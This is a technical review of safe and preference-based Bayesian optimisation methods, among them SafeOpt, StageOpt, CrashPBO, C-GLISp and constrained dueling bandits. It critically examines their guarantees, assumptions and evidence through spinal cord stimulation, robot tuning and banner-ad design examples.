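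SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two groups of settings within the safe set. Expanders are settings where a favourable reading would enlarge the set. After the first row of the table, 2.0 mA is still an expander, because its margin could be as high as 3.0, which would add currents up to 3.5 mA to the safe set. Potential maximisers are settings that could still be the best. The algorithm tries the setting with the greatest uncertainty across both groups.

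A simpler rule would be to pick the most promising setting in the safe set every time. Sui and colleagues found that this rule sometimes got stuck, because it left mediocre settings at the edge of the set untested even when better settings lay beyond them. They also ran SafeOpt on recordings of muscle activity from rats with spinal cord injuries, which covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. They treated a configuration as unsafe if the muscle response fell below a threshold, reasoning that bad configurations set back rehabilitation and are often painful. SafeOpt only rarely chose a configuration below the threshold, while a standard algorithm with no safety test soon did.

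### What the guarantee assumes

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their version of SafeOpt tries only safe settings, and that after enough trials it finds a setting within ε of the best one it could safely reach.

A setting can be safe even though the learner cannot safely reach it. Suppose pulses at 40 hertz and at 1,000 hertz are both comfortable but everything in between hurts. A learner that starts at 40 hertz can never certify the settings in between, so it never gets to 1,000, even if 1,000 gives the best relief. No cautious learner could do better from the same seed and assumptions. A clinician who knows of safe settings in both regions can avoid the problem by including settings from both in the seed.

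The proof also requires the confidence intervals to hold at every setting and in every trial at once, which makes them wider than ordinary 95% intervals. The multiplier β depends on a bound on how irregular the safety function can be, which nobody knows exactly. In their experiments with a small drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 and note that a constant value roughly limits the chance of failure in each trial rather than over the whole run. In one test they tuned two parameters of the flight controller over 30 flights, and no flight fell below the safety threshold.

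The Lipschitz constant is also hard to choose. If the clinician in the example had set L to 1 instead of 2, the first readings would have cleared every current up to 4.0 mA. In a patient whose pain actually rises by 2 points per mA, that current would cause pain of 5.5. If the clinician had set L to 4, the same readings would have cleared only 0.5 mA, and the search would have been very slow. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most existing methods because the way they use smoothness adds a critical hyperparameter to those of the Gaussian process. It also criticises most of them for working only on a finite grid of settings.

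Berkenkamp and colleagues remove the need for L. Their learner certifies a setting if the Gaussian process's lower bound there is at least zero. They prove that this version is still safe, but can no longer prove that it explores everything within reach. It still assumes smoothness, but now entirely through the kernel, the part of the Gaussian process that determines how similar nearby settings should be. They fix the kernel's parameters before the experiment, because fitting them to data the algorithm chooses can produce intervals that miss the true function. A clinician would therefore need a good idea of how quickly pain changes between settings before seeing much data from the patient.

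### StageOpt: first expand, then optimise

When SafeOpt picks the most uncertain setting, it compares uncertainty about utility with uncertainty about safety. This makes sense only if the two are on similar scales. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling them, but that is awkward when utility is inferred from comparisons, because there is no known conversion between units of utility and points on a pain scale.

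Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoid the problem by doing the two jobs one after the other. Their algorithm, StageOpt, works as follows:

1. In the first stage it ignores utility. It builds the safe set in the same way as SafeOpt and repeatedly tries the expander whose safety is most uncertain. The stage ends when this uncertainty falls below ε for every expander, or after a fixed number of trials.
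2. In the second stage it looks for the best setting within the safe set. It tries the setting with the highest upper confidence bound on utility, a standard rule called GP-UCB.

In the clinic, the first stage could consist entirely of questions about comfort, but the patient may then spend many sessions on settings that are informative about pain but give little relief.

Sui and colleagues prove one theorem for each stage. The first has two parts, which hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every setting tried is safe, and after t* trials the learner has certified every setting that it could reach while knowing safety to within ε. Here t* is the smallest whole number for which

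t* / (β²γ) ≥ C(R + 1) / ε².

R is the number of settings that could ever be certified from the seed, C depends only on the noise, and γ measures how much the readings could reveal about the safety function. The theorem assumes that the seed is safe, the noise is well behaved, and the safety function is as smooth as specified in the model.

The safety guarantee applies from the first trial, but the other guarantee can require a very large number of trials. With 200 reachable settings, an ε of 0.1 and the noise level that Sui and colleagues used in their simulations, the right-hand side is about 27,000, and the β and γ terms push the number of trials higher. The simulations ran for only 100 trials. The theorem therefore shows that the safe set eventually grows to its full extent, but it doesn't help in planning a course of treatment.

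The second theorem concerns utility. If the second stage runs for Y trials, with Y large enough that

(4√2 / √Y) × (B√γ + σ√(2γ(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the settings tried is within ζ of the best setting in the expanded safe set. B is the bound on the utility function's irregularity, and σ here is the noise level rather than the Bradley–Terry curve. The proof shows that the average regret over the stage is at most ζ, from which it follows that at least one setting did that well. It does not identify which one, though a learner with numerical readings would usually have a good idea.

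### Replacing the utility reading with a comparison

The second theorem assumes that each trial returns a numerical reading of utility. In an appendix, Sui and colleagues describe a variant in which the patient or an observer compares each setting with the previous one. The safety readings remain numerical, which Sui and colleagues say is necessary to preserve the safety guarantee. They knew of no earlier algorithm for the safe Bayesian dueling bandit problem.

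With this arrangement, each trial involves one setting, so a patient can make 99 comparisons in 100 trials, whereas separate duels would need 198. Both settings in each comparison are also certified as safe, because the earlier one was in the safe set when the patient tried it and the set never shrinks.

The first theorem still holds for this variant because the safety readings are unchanged and the learner still chooses only from the safe set. The printed pseudocode appears to contain an error, because its first stage reverses the main algorithm's instructions for when to expand and when to optimise. Anyone implementing the variant should swap them back, although the error affects only efficiency, since both instructions select from the safe set.

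The second theorem does not carry over to comparisons. Its proof bounds each round's regret by the uncertainty about the chosen setting's utility, and relies on every reading reducing that uncertainty. A comparison may not reduce it, for example when the rule picks the same setting twice in a row.

Sui and colleagues suggest that other dueling algorithms could be used in the second stage, but few have a suitable theorem. In *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one preferential Bayesian method with a regret guarantee, and it needs direct measurements of utility to set its parameters. A clinician who uses the dueling variant can therefore rely on the first theorem for safety, given its assumptions, but has no comparable guarantee that the search will find a good setting.

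In simulations, Sui and colleagues drew random utility and safety functions over a grid of 625 settings and set the safety limit so that roughly three in ten settings were safe. They ran StageOpt and SafeOpt for 100 trials on each of 30 pairs of functions, from ten seeds per pair. One set of runs used a single safety function, another used three, and a third tested the variant, with a single safety function and comparisons in place of utility readings. In all three, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found the best settings sooner.

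They also tried an older method, constrained expected improvement, which limits the risk of each trial separately. To match a 10% risk over 100 trials, they had to limit the risk to 0.1% per trial, which made the method too cautious to find the best setting. All the random functions came from the same kind of Gaussian process that the algorithms assume, so these tests favour both StageOpt and SafeOpt.

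### The spinal cord stimulation trial

The Caltech group that developed StageOpt had already used comparisons to choose stimulation patterns. In Sui, Yue and Burdick's *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (2017), two paralysed patients practised standing while clinicians judged which of two patterns worked better. The researchers used comparisons because neither motion capture nor recordings of muscle activity gave a consistent measure of how well a patient stood. Over 414 comparisons, the algorithm found the patterns the physicians had picked by hand and some good ones they had not picked. It chose pairs at random from the patterns it had not yet ruled out, and it had no safety test. However, the researchers had first used clinical knowledge to cut some 43 million possible patterns to between 1,000 and 10,000.

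The StageOpt trial added a safety constraint. One tetraplegic patient did gripping exercises over ten weeks, in 564 trials, with an implant that had 32 electrodes. The preference-based version of StageOpt chose which electrodes to use, and the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes exhaustively for each choice. Sui and colleagues report three results:

- The algorithm tried no unsafe pattern.
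- The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials.
- After about 400 trials, the patterns it chose were clearly better than the physicians' best.

The timing fits the two-stage design, in which the search for better patterns begins in earnest only once the safe set has stopped growing.

The paper does not say how the researchers measured safety. Its algorithm requires a numerical reading, and its introduction mentions asking patients about comfort as an example of what the first stage might involve, but the account of the trial gives no scale, threshold or measuring instrument. The paper on the earlier trial, which describes a similar set-up, does not mention any safety measurement either. This omission matters a good deal for the first result. If the reading was a comfort score, it may have drifted from day to day, whereas the theorem assumes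 random noise around a fixed value. If a clinician judged each pattern acceptable or not, the theorem does not apply as stated, and the method is closer to those that learn from human safety labels.

None of the 564 trials was unsafe. That would put the risk per trial below about 0.5% with 95% confidence if the trials were independent and equally risky, but they were neither, because the algorithm stayed close to patterns it had already tested. There was also no comparison group in which patterns were chosen without the safety test, so it is unclear how many unsafe patterns an ordinary search would have tried. If most of the nearby patterns were harmless, even an algorithm that ignored safety could have had no unsafe trials.

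The comparison with the physicians is harder to interpret because patients can improve with practice and stimulation may produce lasting gains. In *Engaging cervical spinal circuitry with non-invasive spinal stimulation and buspirone*, six people with severe injuries received stimulation through the skin together with a drug. Their average hand strength more than tripled, and some of the improvement persisted long after treatment ended. A pattern first tried in week eight might therefore look better than one from week one only because the patient had become stronger. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the patient does not improve over time.

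Comparing consecutive trials gives some protection, because slow recovery would raise the results under both settings by almost the same amount and mostly cancel out. But this does not settle the comparison with the physicians' best pattern unless someone tested that pattern again late in the trial, and Sui and colleagues do not report whether anyone did. They also plot a numerical utility for every trial without explaining how they derived it from preferences.

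A single patient without a control can show that the procedure is workable, because the algorithm ran for ten weeks in real sessions and proposed patterns that the clinicians were willing to use and judged to be good. It cannot show that the algorithm caused the improvement, that it would outperform physicians given 564 trials of their own, or that it would be as safe in someone else. *Expanding Indications for Epidural Spinal Cord Stimulation in Spinal Cord Injury* describes a trial of non-invasive stimulation for arm and hand function that enrolled 65 people. That trial tested a treatment rather than a search algorithm, but an algorithm that chooses treatments would need evidence on a similar scale.

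### Constraints that the search may violate

Some constraints do not have to hold during the search. For example, a designer can safely look at an advertisement that few people would click on, as long as the final version does better. *Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae et al., 2025) addresses this kind of problem. A person compares two options for quality, and a computer evaluates a constraint function c for both. An option is feasible if c is at least λ.

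Their method chooses each pair by maximising a score called EUBOC, the expected utility of the best option with constraints:

EUBOC(x, y) = P(c(x) ≥ λ and c(y) ≥ λ) × E[max{f(x), f(y)}].

The first factor is the probability that both options are feasible, according to a Gaussian process fitted to the constraint values. Iwai and colleagues simplify the calculation by multiplying the two options' separate probabilities, as if they were independent. The second factor is EUBO, an existing score that favours pairs likely to contain a very good option. Menn and colleagues count EUBO-based methods among the best currently available for preferential Bayesian optimisation.

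StageOpt excludes any setting that it cannot certify as safe, whereas EUBOC lets a high expected utility make up for a high risk of violating the constraint. Suppose one pair has an expected best utility of 2 and a 90% chance that both options are feasible, while another has an expected best utility of 5 and a 40% chance. Multiplying these gives scores of 1.8 and 2.0, so EUBOC shows the second pair, even though at least one of its options probably violates the constraint. Even if every pair it chose had a 90% chance of being feasible, and the outcomes were independent, EUBOC would get through 50 comparisons without a violation less than 1% of the time.

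The score also depends on the zero point of utility, which comparisons cannot determine. Adding 10 to every utility changes the scores to 10.8 for the cautious pair and 6.0 for the bold one, so the cautious pair now ranks higher. If the utilities are negative, a higher probability of feasibility lowers the score. With an expected best utility of −1, a pair that is 90% likely to be feasible scores −0.9 and one that is 40% likely scores −0.4, so the riskier pair ranks higher. The constrained method from which Iwai and colleagues borrowed the idea does not have this problem, because it multiplies the probability by expected improvement, which measures a difference in utility and is never negative. How much the problem matters for EUBOC depends on the level of the utilities in the fitted model.

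The method nevertheless did well in simulations. Iwai and colleagues ran it 50 times on each of two artificial problems, one with two parameters and one with six, with 50 comparisons per run. They compared it with random sampling, with EUBO alone, and with a version of EUBO that automatically counted the feasible option as the winner when only one of the two was feasible. EUBOC came closest to the best feasible option on both problems. It also chose feasible options throughout the two-parameter runs and almost always in the six-parameter runs.

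Much of this success came from a warm start. Before the first comparison, the researchers evaluated the constraint at 200 random points and fitted the constraint model to the results. Without this step, the method still beat the alternatives, but it had to learn the feasible region during the optimisation. The warm start is possible only if violating the constraint does no harm. A clinician could not first try 200 random settings on a patient to find out which ones hurt.

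The banner task was more realistic. EUBOC adjusted six colour parameters of an advertisement to match a target image, with a program standing in for the designer. The predicted click-through rate, the share of viewers who click, had to reach a minimum. The predictions came from a model trained on past advertisements and took 0.3 milliseconds each, which made a warm start with 1,000 random versions practical. The minimum was the average prediction for these versions, so roughly half of all random versions would be feasible if the predictions were spread evenly around the average. About 90% of the versions that EUBOC chose were feasible, so over 50 comparisons about ten of the 100 versions shown were below the minimum. Without the warm start, the method did no better than the alternatives.

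Iwai and colleagues had good reason not to rely on designers' judgment of clicks. They asked 12 professional designers to rank three versions of each of three advertisements by expected clicks. Only 3 of the 36 rankings matched the real order, while random guessing would get about six right. The designers' own preferences predicted clicks no better. With only three advertisements, this is weak evidence about designers in general, but it is consistent with the clinicians' comparisons described earlier, in which the preferred answer was often no safer than the other.

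In the main study, 11 professional designers recoloured two advertisements, making 50 choices for each. For one advertisement, the system handled the click-through rate and the designers considered only their own taste, while for the other they had to consider both. They took an average of 4.2 seconds per choice. Between seven and nine designers answered each of the four questions about the system favourably. The questions covered its handling of click-through rates and how stressful it was to use. One designer complained that the version without the constraint had often produced "ridiculously bad" candidates. The designers knew which version they were using, and the researchers had told them the prediction model was validated. The study measured their opinions of the system rather than the clicks the finished advertisements received.

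Iwai and colleagues overstate their method's novelty when they describe it as the first to add inequality constraints to preferential Bayesian optimisation. StageOpt's dueling variant, published seven years earlier, also fits Gaussian processes to comparisons and to a constraint that must stay above a threshold, but they do not cite it. C-GLISp (2021) also optimises from comparisons under unknown constraints, which it learns from people's labels. One could argue that C-GLISp is not Bayesian because it models utility without a Gaussian process, but that argument does not apply to StageOpt. The EUBOC score does appear to be new, as does its use for constraints that may be violated during the search.

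## When people label outcomes as unsafe

Often no instrument can measure whether an outcome was acceptable, so the learner has to rely on what a person reports. After trying a new setting, the patient can say whether it was better than the last one and whether it was acceptable. The second answer is a safety label. It needs no sensor or pain scale, but it carries less information than a numerical reading, and the patient can give it only after trying the setting and feeling its effects.

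### A label is a comparison with the limit

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, model both answers with the σ curve. Let τ be the utility of a setting that is only just acceptable. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ((f(A) − f(B)) / c_p)

P(A labelled safe) = σ((f(A) − τ) / c_o),

where c_p and c_o set how noisy the two kinds of answer are. Apart from the noise, the second formula is the first with B replaced by an imaginary option whose utility is exactly τ.

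Labels can therefore separate the high and low worlds described earlier, just as duels with an anchor at the limit can, but labels do not require the patient to feel the anchor.

Even with labels, the learner can infer only how far an option's utility is from the limit, but that is all the constraint requires. Cosner and colleagues set this limit, τ, to 0 in advance. Their Gaussian process also starts with an average utility of 0 everywhere, so they in effect assume that an untried option has an even chance of being safe, which is too optimistic if most options are harmful.

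Labels may also be noisier than comparisons. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, expect this because a person needs to remember all their past experience to label consistently, but only the current and previous options to compare. In their simulations, they made labels about five times as noisy as comparisons. With that much noise, certifying a setting 1 unit above the limit would be as hard as using comparisons to certify one 0.2 above it. By the earlier calculation, that would take about 600 labels instead of 28 duels. They chose the factor of five rather than measuring it, but they also tested their method on three people walking in a powered exoskeleton and list the high noise in those people's labels as a limitation.

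### Safety-Aware LineCoSpar

The algorithm of Cosner and colleagues, Safety-Aware LineCoSpar, works as follows:

1. It tries a few random options, and the user compares them and labels each one safe or unsafe.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to all the answers. The joint likelihood is the product of the probabilities of every comparison and every label.
3. It draws a random line through the option that currently looks best, and considers only options near the line and those already tried. This keeps the computation manageable when there are several parameters.
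4. It discards any option that fails a safety rule.
5. It draws a random utility function from the fitted model and picks the remaining option that is best under that function. It repeats this draw for each new trial in the round, then collects more answers.

Safety labels and preference comparisons both concern the same utility function, so each helps to interpret the other. If the user has labelled A safe and prefers B to A, B is probably safe too.

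The safety rule in step 4 comes from Li and colleagues. It keeps an option x if

μ(x) + λs(x) > τ,

where μ(x) is the predicted utility and s(x) its uncertainty. With a positive λ, an option stays in if its upper bound clears the limit, so the algorithm gives it the benefit of the doubt. With a negative λ, the lower bound has to clear the limit. SafeOpt's lower-bound rule, with its usual multiplier of 2, corresponds to λ = −2. The table applies three values of λ to four options, with the limit at 0.

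| Predicted utility | Chance of being safe | λ = 0.5 | λ = −0.5 | λ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 ± 0.2 | 99.9% | keep | keep | keep |
| 0.3 ± 0.4 | 77% | keep | keep | discard |
| −0.2 ± 0.6 | 37% | keep | discard | discard |
| −1.0 ± 0.4 | 0.6% | discard | discard | discard |

Under the model, λ = 0.5 keeps any option with at least a 31% chance of being safe, λ = −0.5 requires 69%, and λ = −2 requires 98%. The sign matters most for options far from anything the user has tried, whose predicted utility is still 0. A positive λ keeps all of them, so the search can go anywhere, while a negative λ discards them until good results nearby raise their predicted utility, so the search has to work outwards from what the user has tried.

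Cosner and colleagues describe their approach as more optimistic than safe exploration, but they set λ to −0.5 for the robot, so they were still using a lower bound, though a much more lenient one than SafeOpt's. Under the model, an option that passed could still have a 31% chance of being unsafe.

In 50 simulated runs, lower values of λ led to fewer unsafe trials and only slightly slower learning. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that their algorithm predicted preferences among acceptable options about as well with λ = −0.45 as with no restriction. Both teams drew test functions from the kind of Gaussian process that their algorithms assume, so the results are probably optimistic.

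The four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles to a goal. A safety filter altered its velocity commands whenever it came too close to an obstacle. With parameters derived from worst-case theory, the simulated robot stayed safe but failed to progress towards the goal. The team therefore used the algorithm to tune the filter's four parameters, which allowed 13,310 combinations. The user watched three runs per round, for 30 rounds in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass. In simulation, the algorithm found a setting that took the robot between the obstacles, with only minor safety violations during the search. The laboratory and outdoor rounds each continued until the user was satisfied.

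These 120 runs show that a person can tune a real safety filter this way in a reasonable time. Cosner and colleagues did not repeat the robot trials without labels, so the number of unsafe runs the labels prevented is unknown. The filter stayed on throughout, so they could treat an unsafe setting as undesirable rather than catastrophic.

### CrashPBO

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, a method that turns the labels into comparisons. A crash is any behaviour the user does not want, provided the system can recover from it. When a trial crashes, the program adds virtual comparisons in which that trial loses to every successful trial so far. Each later success likewise beats every earlier crash. After ten successes and three crashes, the data include 30 comparisons that nobody made. The program then fits a Gaussian process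 to all the comparisons, real and virtual, and chooses the next duel with the EUBO score described earlier.

The method is easy to add to existing software and has no threshold or caution parameter to set. However, because the labels are used only as comparisons, the fitted utilities again have no meaningful zero. The model ranks crashes below successes but has no boundary between them, so the program cannot test whether an untried option is safe. It avoids options near past crashes only because the model predicts low utility there. The labels have no effect until something crashes. A mistaken crash report also counts many times, because after ten successes it adds ten comparisons. Menn and colleagues state that the method does not guarantee safety.

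They tested it on four standard functions and on random functions with one to eight parameters, setting the crash threshold so that about half of all options crashed. The results depended on how the program chose its duels.

| Each duel compares | Crashes per trial, ordinary EUBO | Crashes per trial, CrashPBO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new option with the best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 | 63% |
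| A new option with the previous one | 0.34 | 0.17 | 50% |
| Two new options | 0.18 | 0.12 | 33% |

The 63% reduction in crashes that Menn and colleagues report in their abstract comes from the first row. Ordinary EUBO crashed least when it compared two new options, and CrashPBO's best result had about 39% fewer crashes than that. In every row, the final option was slightly better with crash labels.

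The other baselines were random search, a standard optimiser called max-value entropy search, and SafeOpt, all of which received numerical readings. SafeOpt rarely crashed on random functions that matched its assumptions, but it explored so little that it found no better options than random search. It crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO on the standard functions. Menn and colleagues attribute SafeOpt's crashes to the rules of thumb they had to use to set its Gaussian process parameters. A method with a safety guarantee can therefore do worse than one without if its assumptions are wrong.

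The team also tried CrashPBO on three robots:

- **A small quadcopter doing backflips.** Three lab members each tuned two timing parameters over 15 trials, with two or three crashes apiece. They ended up with different flips, one small, one round and one fast. A crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds, against 25 for a successful one.
- **A pendulum that a motor swings upright.** CrashPBO failed to swing it up in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 8 for EUBO and 9 for random search. With a weight added, the failures were 6, 8 and 12.
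- **A self-balancing unicycle robot.** A driver tuned four parameters for a figure-of-eight course and a ramp, and reported four crashes on the first and three on the second.

Only the pendulum test compared the method with others, and with one run of 20 trials per condition, a difference between 4 and 8 failures could easily be chance. The three "crashes" on the ramp were complaints that the robot turned too slowly. Menn and colleagues' definition allows this use of the label, but a low crash count therefore does not by itself show that the search was safe.

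### Learning the boundary separately

Zhu, Piga and Bemporad (2021), in *C-GLISp*, give the constraint its own model. After each trial the user says whether the option was feasible, whether it was satisfactory, and whether it beat the best one so far. The program fits one function to the preferences and estimates the probability of feasibility at a new point as a weighted average of past labels, with nearby trials counting most. It does the same for satisfaction. It then picks the option that minimises

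predicted cost − exploration bonus + δ_G × P(infeasible) + δ_S × P(unsatisfactory).

Cost here is the reverse of utility, rescaled to be comparable with the other terms. The weights δ_G and δ_S shrink when the program predicts past labels badly, so that a poor model of the boundary does not block good options. Infeasibility only adds a penalty, so the program may still try an option predicted to be infeasible if that option looks good enough. The probability also includes no measure of uncertainty, so a point midway between one feasible and one infeasible trial gets a value of 0.5, however far away both are.

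Zhu and colleagues compared C-GLISp with GLISp, an earlier version without labels, on three artificial problems with 100 runs each. On the hardest, C-GLISp ended with a feasible option in 96 runs, GLISp in 66 and a preferential Bayesian method in 33. But when GLISp found the feasible region, it usually got closer to the optimum. On the hardest problem, 28 GLISp runs and no C-GLISp runs finished within 5% of the best feasible value. Zhu and colleagues explain that C-GLISp uses more of its trials to look for other feasible regions.

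They also used C-GLISp to tune a simulated self-driving car that had to keep its lane and overtake another vehicle. After 50 simulated drives, the first author, acting as the judge, had a feasible and satisfactory controller. They offer no proof that the method converges to the best option. Menn and colleagues did not include C-GLISp among their baselines, so their results do not show whether a separate boundary model prevents more crashes than virtual comparisons.

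### When only the limit is unknown

Sometimes the objective is easy to calculate and only the human limit is unknown. For example, the clinician may want the setting that uses the least battery power among those the patient finds acceptable. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, study this problem. Each option has a list of features x, a known reward θ·x and an unknown constraint value φ·x. The learner must find

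the option with the largest θ·x among those with φ·x ≤ τ.

Testing an option gives a noisy measurement of its constraint value. The learner may test options that exceed the limit, and only its final recommendation has to satisfy it. Lindner and colleagues intend this for simulations, where testing an unsafe option causes no harm.

Write m(x) for an option's margin, the distance between its constraint value and the limit. To have a probability of error of at most δ, any learner needs on average at least

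2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) × max v(x)/m(x)²

tests, where v(x) measures how poorly the learner's mix of tests pins down option x. The maximum covers only the best permitted option and those with at least as much reward, because the learner has to establish that the first is allowed and that the better ones are not. It can ignore the rest. If a single option matters, its margin is 0.1, the noise has a variance of 1 and δ is 0.05, the bound is about 420 tests. Halving the margin quadruples it, as with duels against an anchor.

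The Adaptive Constraint Learning algorithm keeps a list of undecided options. An option stays on the list while its confidence interval includes the limit and its reward exceeds that of the best option already certified as permitted. In each round, the algorithm chooses tests that shrink the largest uncertainty on the list, then removes options that no longer meet both conditions. When the list is empty, it returns the best certified option, which is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. With d features and a smallest margin of C, it needs at most about d/C² tests, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

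In a driving simulator, the algorithm had to choose a controller that held a target speed while obeying rules such as keeping a distance from other cars. The feedback was a yes-or-no label, and Lindner and colleagues treated the constraint value as the probability of a particular answer. To keep its guarantee, the algorithm needed about 100,000 labels, which would take a person about 140 hours at five seconds each. Narrowing the confidence intervals by hand cut the number to about 1,000 but gave up the guarantee. The algorithm still found the right answer in every test as long as the intervals were not too narrow.

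The same simulator shows an advantage of learning a limit separately from the reward. When the researchers changed the car's goal or blocked the road, the learned constraint still worked, while a penalty for breaking the rules needed a new weight each time. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) extends the problem to cases where the reward is also unknown. It uses numerical safety readings, and its guarantee covers only the final choice, up to a small tolerance.

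### Labels for whole runs

A robot or a car takes many actions in sequence, and labelling each one would be tedious. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) lets the judge label a whole run, or a segment of one, as unsafe if anything unsafe happened in it. In the clinic, the patient would use several settings in a day and say in the evening whether any of them had been unacceptable. The learner would then have to work out which setting was unacceptable.

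If the steps are independent, the probability that a run is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. This product is awkward to use in training. Over 1,000 steps that each have a 99% chance of being safe, it is about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its run and train a network to predict those labels. For a given step, the best possible prediction is

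times it appeared in safe runs / times it appeared in any run,

and they count the step as unsafe if this is below one half. Suppose a harmful setting appears on six days, all of which the patient labels bad. Its score is 0, so the learner identifies it. A harmless setting that happens to appear on six bad days and four good ones scores 0.4, and the learner wrongly counts it as harmful too.

If the labels are correct, all the errors are cautious in this way. Chirra and colleagues therefore prove that any policy that stays within the cost limit under the learned costs also does so under the true ones. They assume that the labelled data include every situation the policy could meet. This is impossible for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, so in practice the network has to estimate costs for situations nobody has labelled.

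In seven of eleven simulated tasks, the method earned at least about 80% of the reward from the best run of an algorithm that was given the true costs. In one task that restricted a robot's position, the method broke the constraint on 1.9% of steps, compared with 0.4% for that algorithm. A script supplied all the labels, without errors. Labels for whole runs were too coarse for the tasks with small obstacles and for the driving tests, where an untrained driver was so unsafe that every long segment would have been labelled unsafe. The script labelled individual steps in those tasks instead.

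### The harm comes before the label

All these methods learn where the limit lies partly by crossing it. SafeOpt can avoid this because a pain score of 2.4 shows how much room is left, whereas the label "acceptable" does not. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) illustrates the difference with a safety function known to be a straight line. Even noisy numerical readings are enough to determine whether almost any option is safe, except those near the limit, but error-free labels leave every option between the safe and unsafe examples undecided.

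Inconsistent answers would help somewhat, as they do in duels. Under the logistic model with c_o = 1, a patient would call a setting unacceptable 12% of the time when it is 2 units above the limit and 27% of the time when it is 1 unit above. The clinician could therefore notice a rising share of complaints before reaching the limit, but estimating that share takes many repeated trials.

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, use such a model with a pessimistic bound so that, with high probability, every action is safe until the end of the run. They assume that the features that determine safety are known, that similar situations have similar features, and that a known cautious policy keeps the situation from changing quickly. The last assumption matters because a car that is safe now may have no safe action a second later.

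Bennett and colleagues avoid the harm by asking about actions that the learner has not taken. Between runs, a person labels the possible actions in situations the learner has encountered. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot can label rolling forward at the top of the stairs as unsafe without watching the robot fall. The learner follows only policies that are safe under every safety rule consistent with the labels, so it never takes an unsafe action in training. This guarantee holds if the labels are correct, the true rule is among those the learner considers, and the learner starts with a policy known to be safe. The approach suits dangers that an onlooker can foresee, but a patient cannot label an unfamiliar pulse in advance without knowing how it will feel.

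People can also judge imagined outcomes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) used a learned simulator to generate them. After 20 minutes of feedback, learning from comparisons gave considerably better performance than learning from occasional labels. Comparisons alone had no obvious effect on safety once the system was in use, but safety improved when people also justified their preferences.

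### When people prefer the unsafe option

Safety-Aware LineCoSpar and CrashPBO both place preference and safety on a single scale, which implies that every unsafe option is worse than every safe one. This is reasonable for a drone that hits the ground, since nothing about that flight is desirable, but less reasonable for pain relief. Suppose setting X relieves the patient's pain well but its pulses hurt too much, while setting Y is comfortable but does very little. Out of 100 answers to each question, the patient prefers X to Y 88 times, calls X unacceptable 88 times and calls Y acceptable 88 times.

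The comparisons place X about 2 units above Y, while the labels place X 2 units below the limit and Y 2 units above it. No single scale fits both. If the two kinds of answer are equally noisy, the best-fitting utilities place X and Y exactly at the limit. The model then assigns a 50% probability to either answer on all three questions, although the patient answered each quite consistently.

When one of the two options crashed, CrashPBO discards the patient's real preference and records a virtual defeat for the crashed option. This removes the contradiction, but it also removes the evidence that stronger pulses give more relief. That is a problem when the best permitted setting lies just below the limit, because the defeats recorded for slightly stronger settings also lower the estimated utility of that setting.

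C-GLISp can represent an option that is well liked and unsafe, because it fits preference and feasibility separately. But this helps only if people ignore safety when they compare options. In the driving study, the judge gave feasibility the highest priority when comparing controllers, so the preferences already contained much of the information in the labels. To get the full benefit, the clinician would have to ask the patient to compare options on relief alone, which may be difficult for someone who has just felt a painful pulse.

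## When each comparison uses up a limited budget

A safety limit can also apply to a total. For example, the clinician might accept any single use of a strong setting but limit the total amount of strong stimulation over the course of treatment. The learner then only has to track the total and stop before exceeding the limit, without first showing that each setting is safe. Learning is still difficult because the comparisons that reveal the best setting may be the ones that use up the allowance.

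Deb, Saha and Banerjee (2024), in *Think Before You Duel*, call this problem the constrained dueling bandit. Each round works as follows:

1. The learner picks two options to compare. It may also skip the round, which costs nothing and reveals nothing.
2. It sees which option won and measures how much of each resource each option consumed, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Play ends after T rounds, or as soon as the total consumption of any resource exceeds its budget B.

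As in StageOpt's dueling variant, only the objective depends on comparisons, because the learner measures consumption directly.

### When a budget is a fair model of safety

A budget suits harm that adds up, such as a drug that accumulates in the body or a dose of radiation. One duel consumes at most 2 units, so a learner that stops once fewer than 2 units remain cannot exceed the budget, however badly it learns. This guarantee requires only that consumption is measured accurately and, unlike SafeOpt's, does not assume smoothness.

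A budget is a poor model when a single exposure could injure the patient. Ten exposures of 0.1 count the same as one of 1.0, and the learner finds out that a setting is harsh by using it. The algorithm of Deb, Saha and Banerjee starts by choosing every option with equal probability, so the patient would probably feel the harshest setting early on. Twenty units in one afternoon also count the same as 20 units over a year. The learner has no reason to use less than the full budget, so a clinician who wants to minimise the patient's exposure would also have to count it against utility.

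### The best plan under a budget

Under a budget, mixing options can do much better than using the single best option every time, which would be the best plan without a budget. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013), which introduced the version of this problem with numerical rewards, gives an example that is easy to adapt to the clinic. Suppose two settings give equal relief but stimulate different nerve sites, and each site can take 100 uses. Either setting alone lasts for 100 uses, while alternating between them gives 200.

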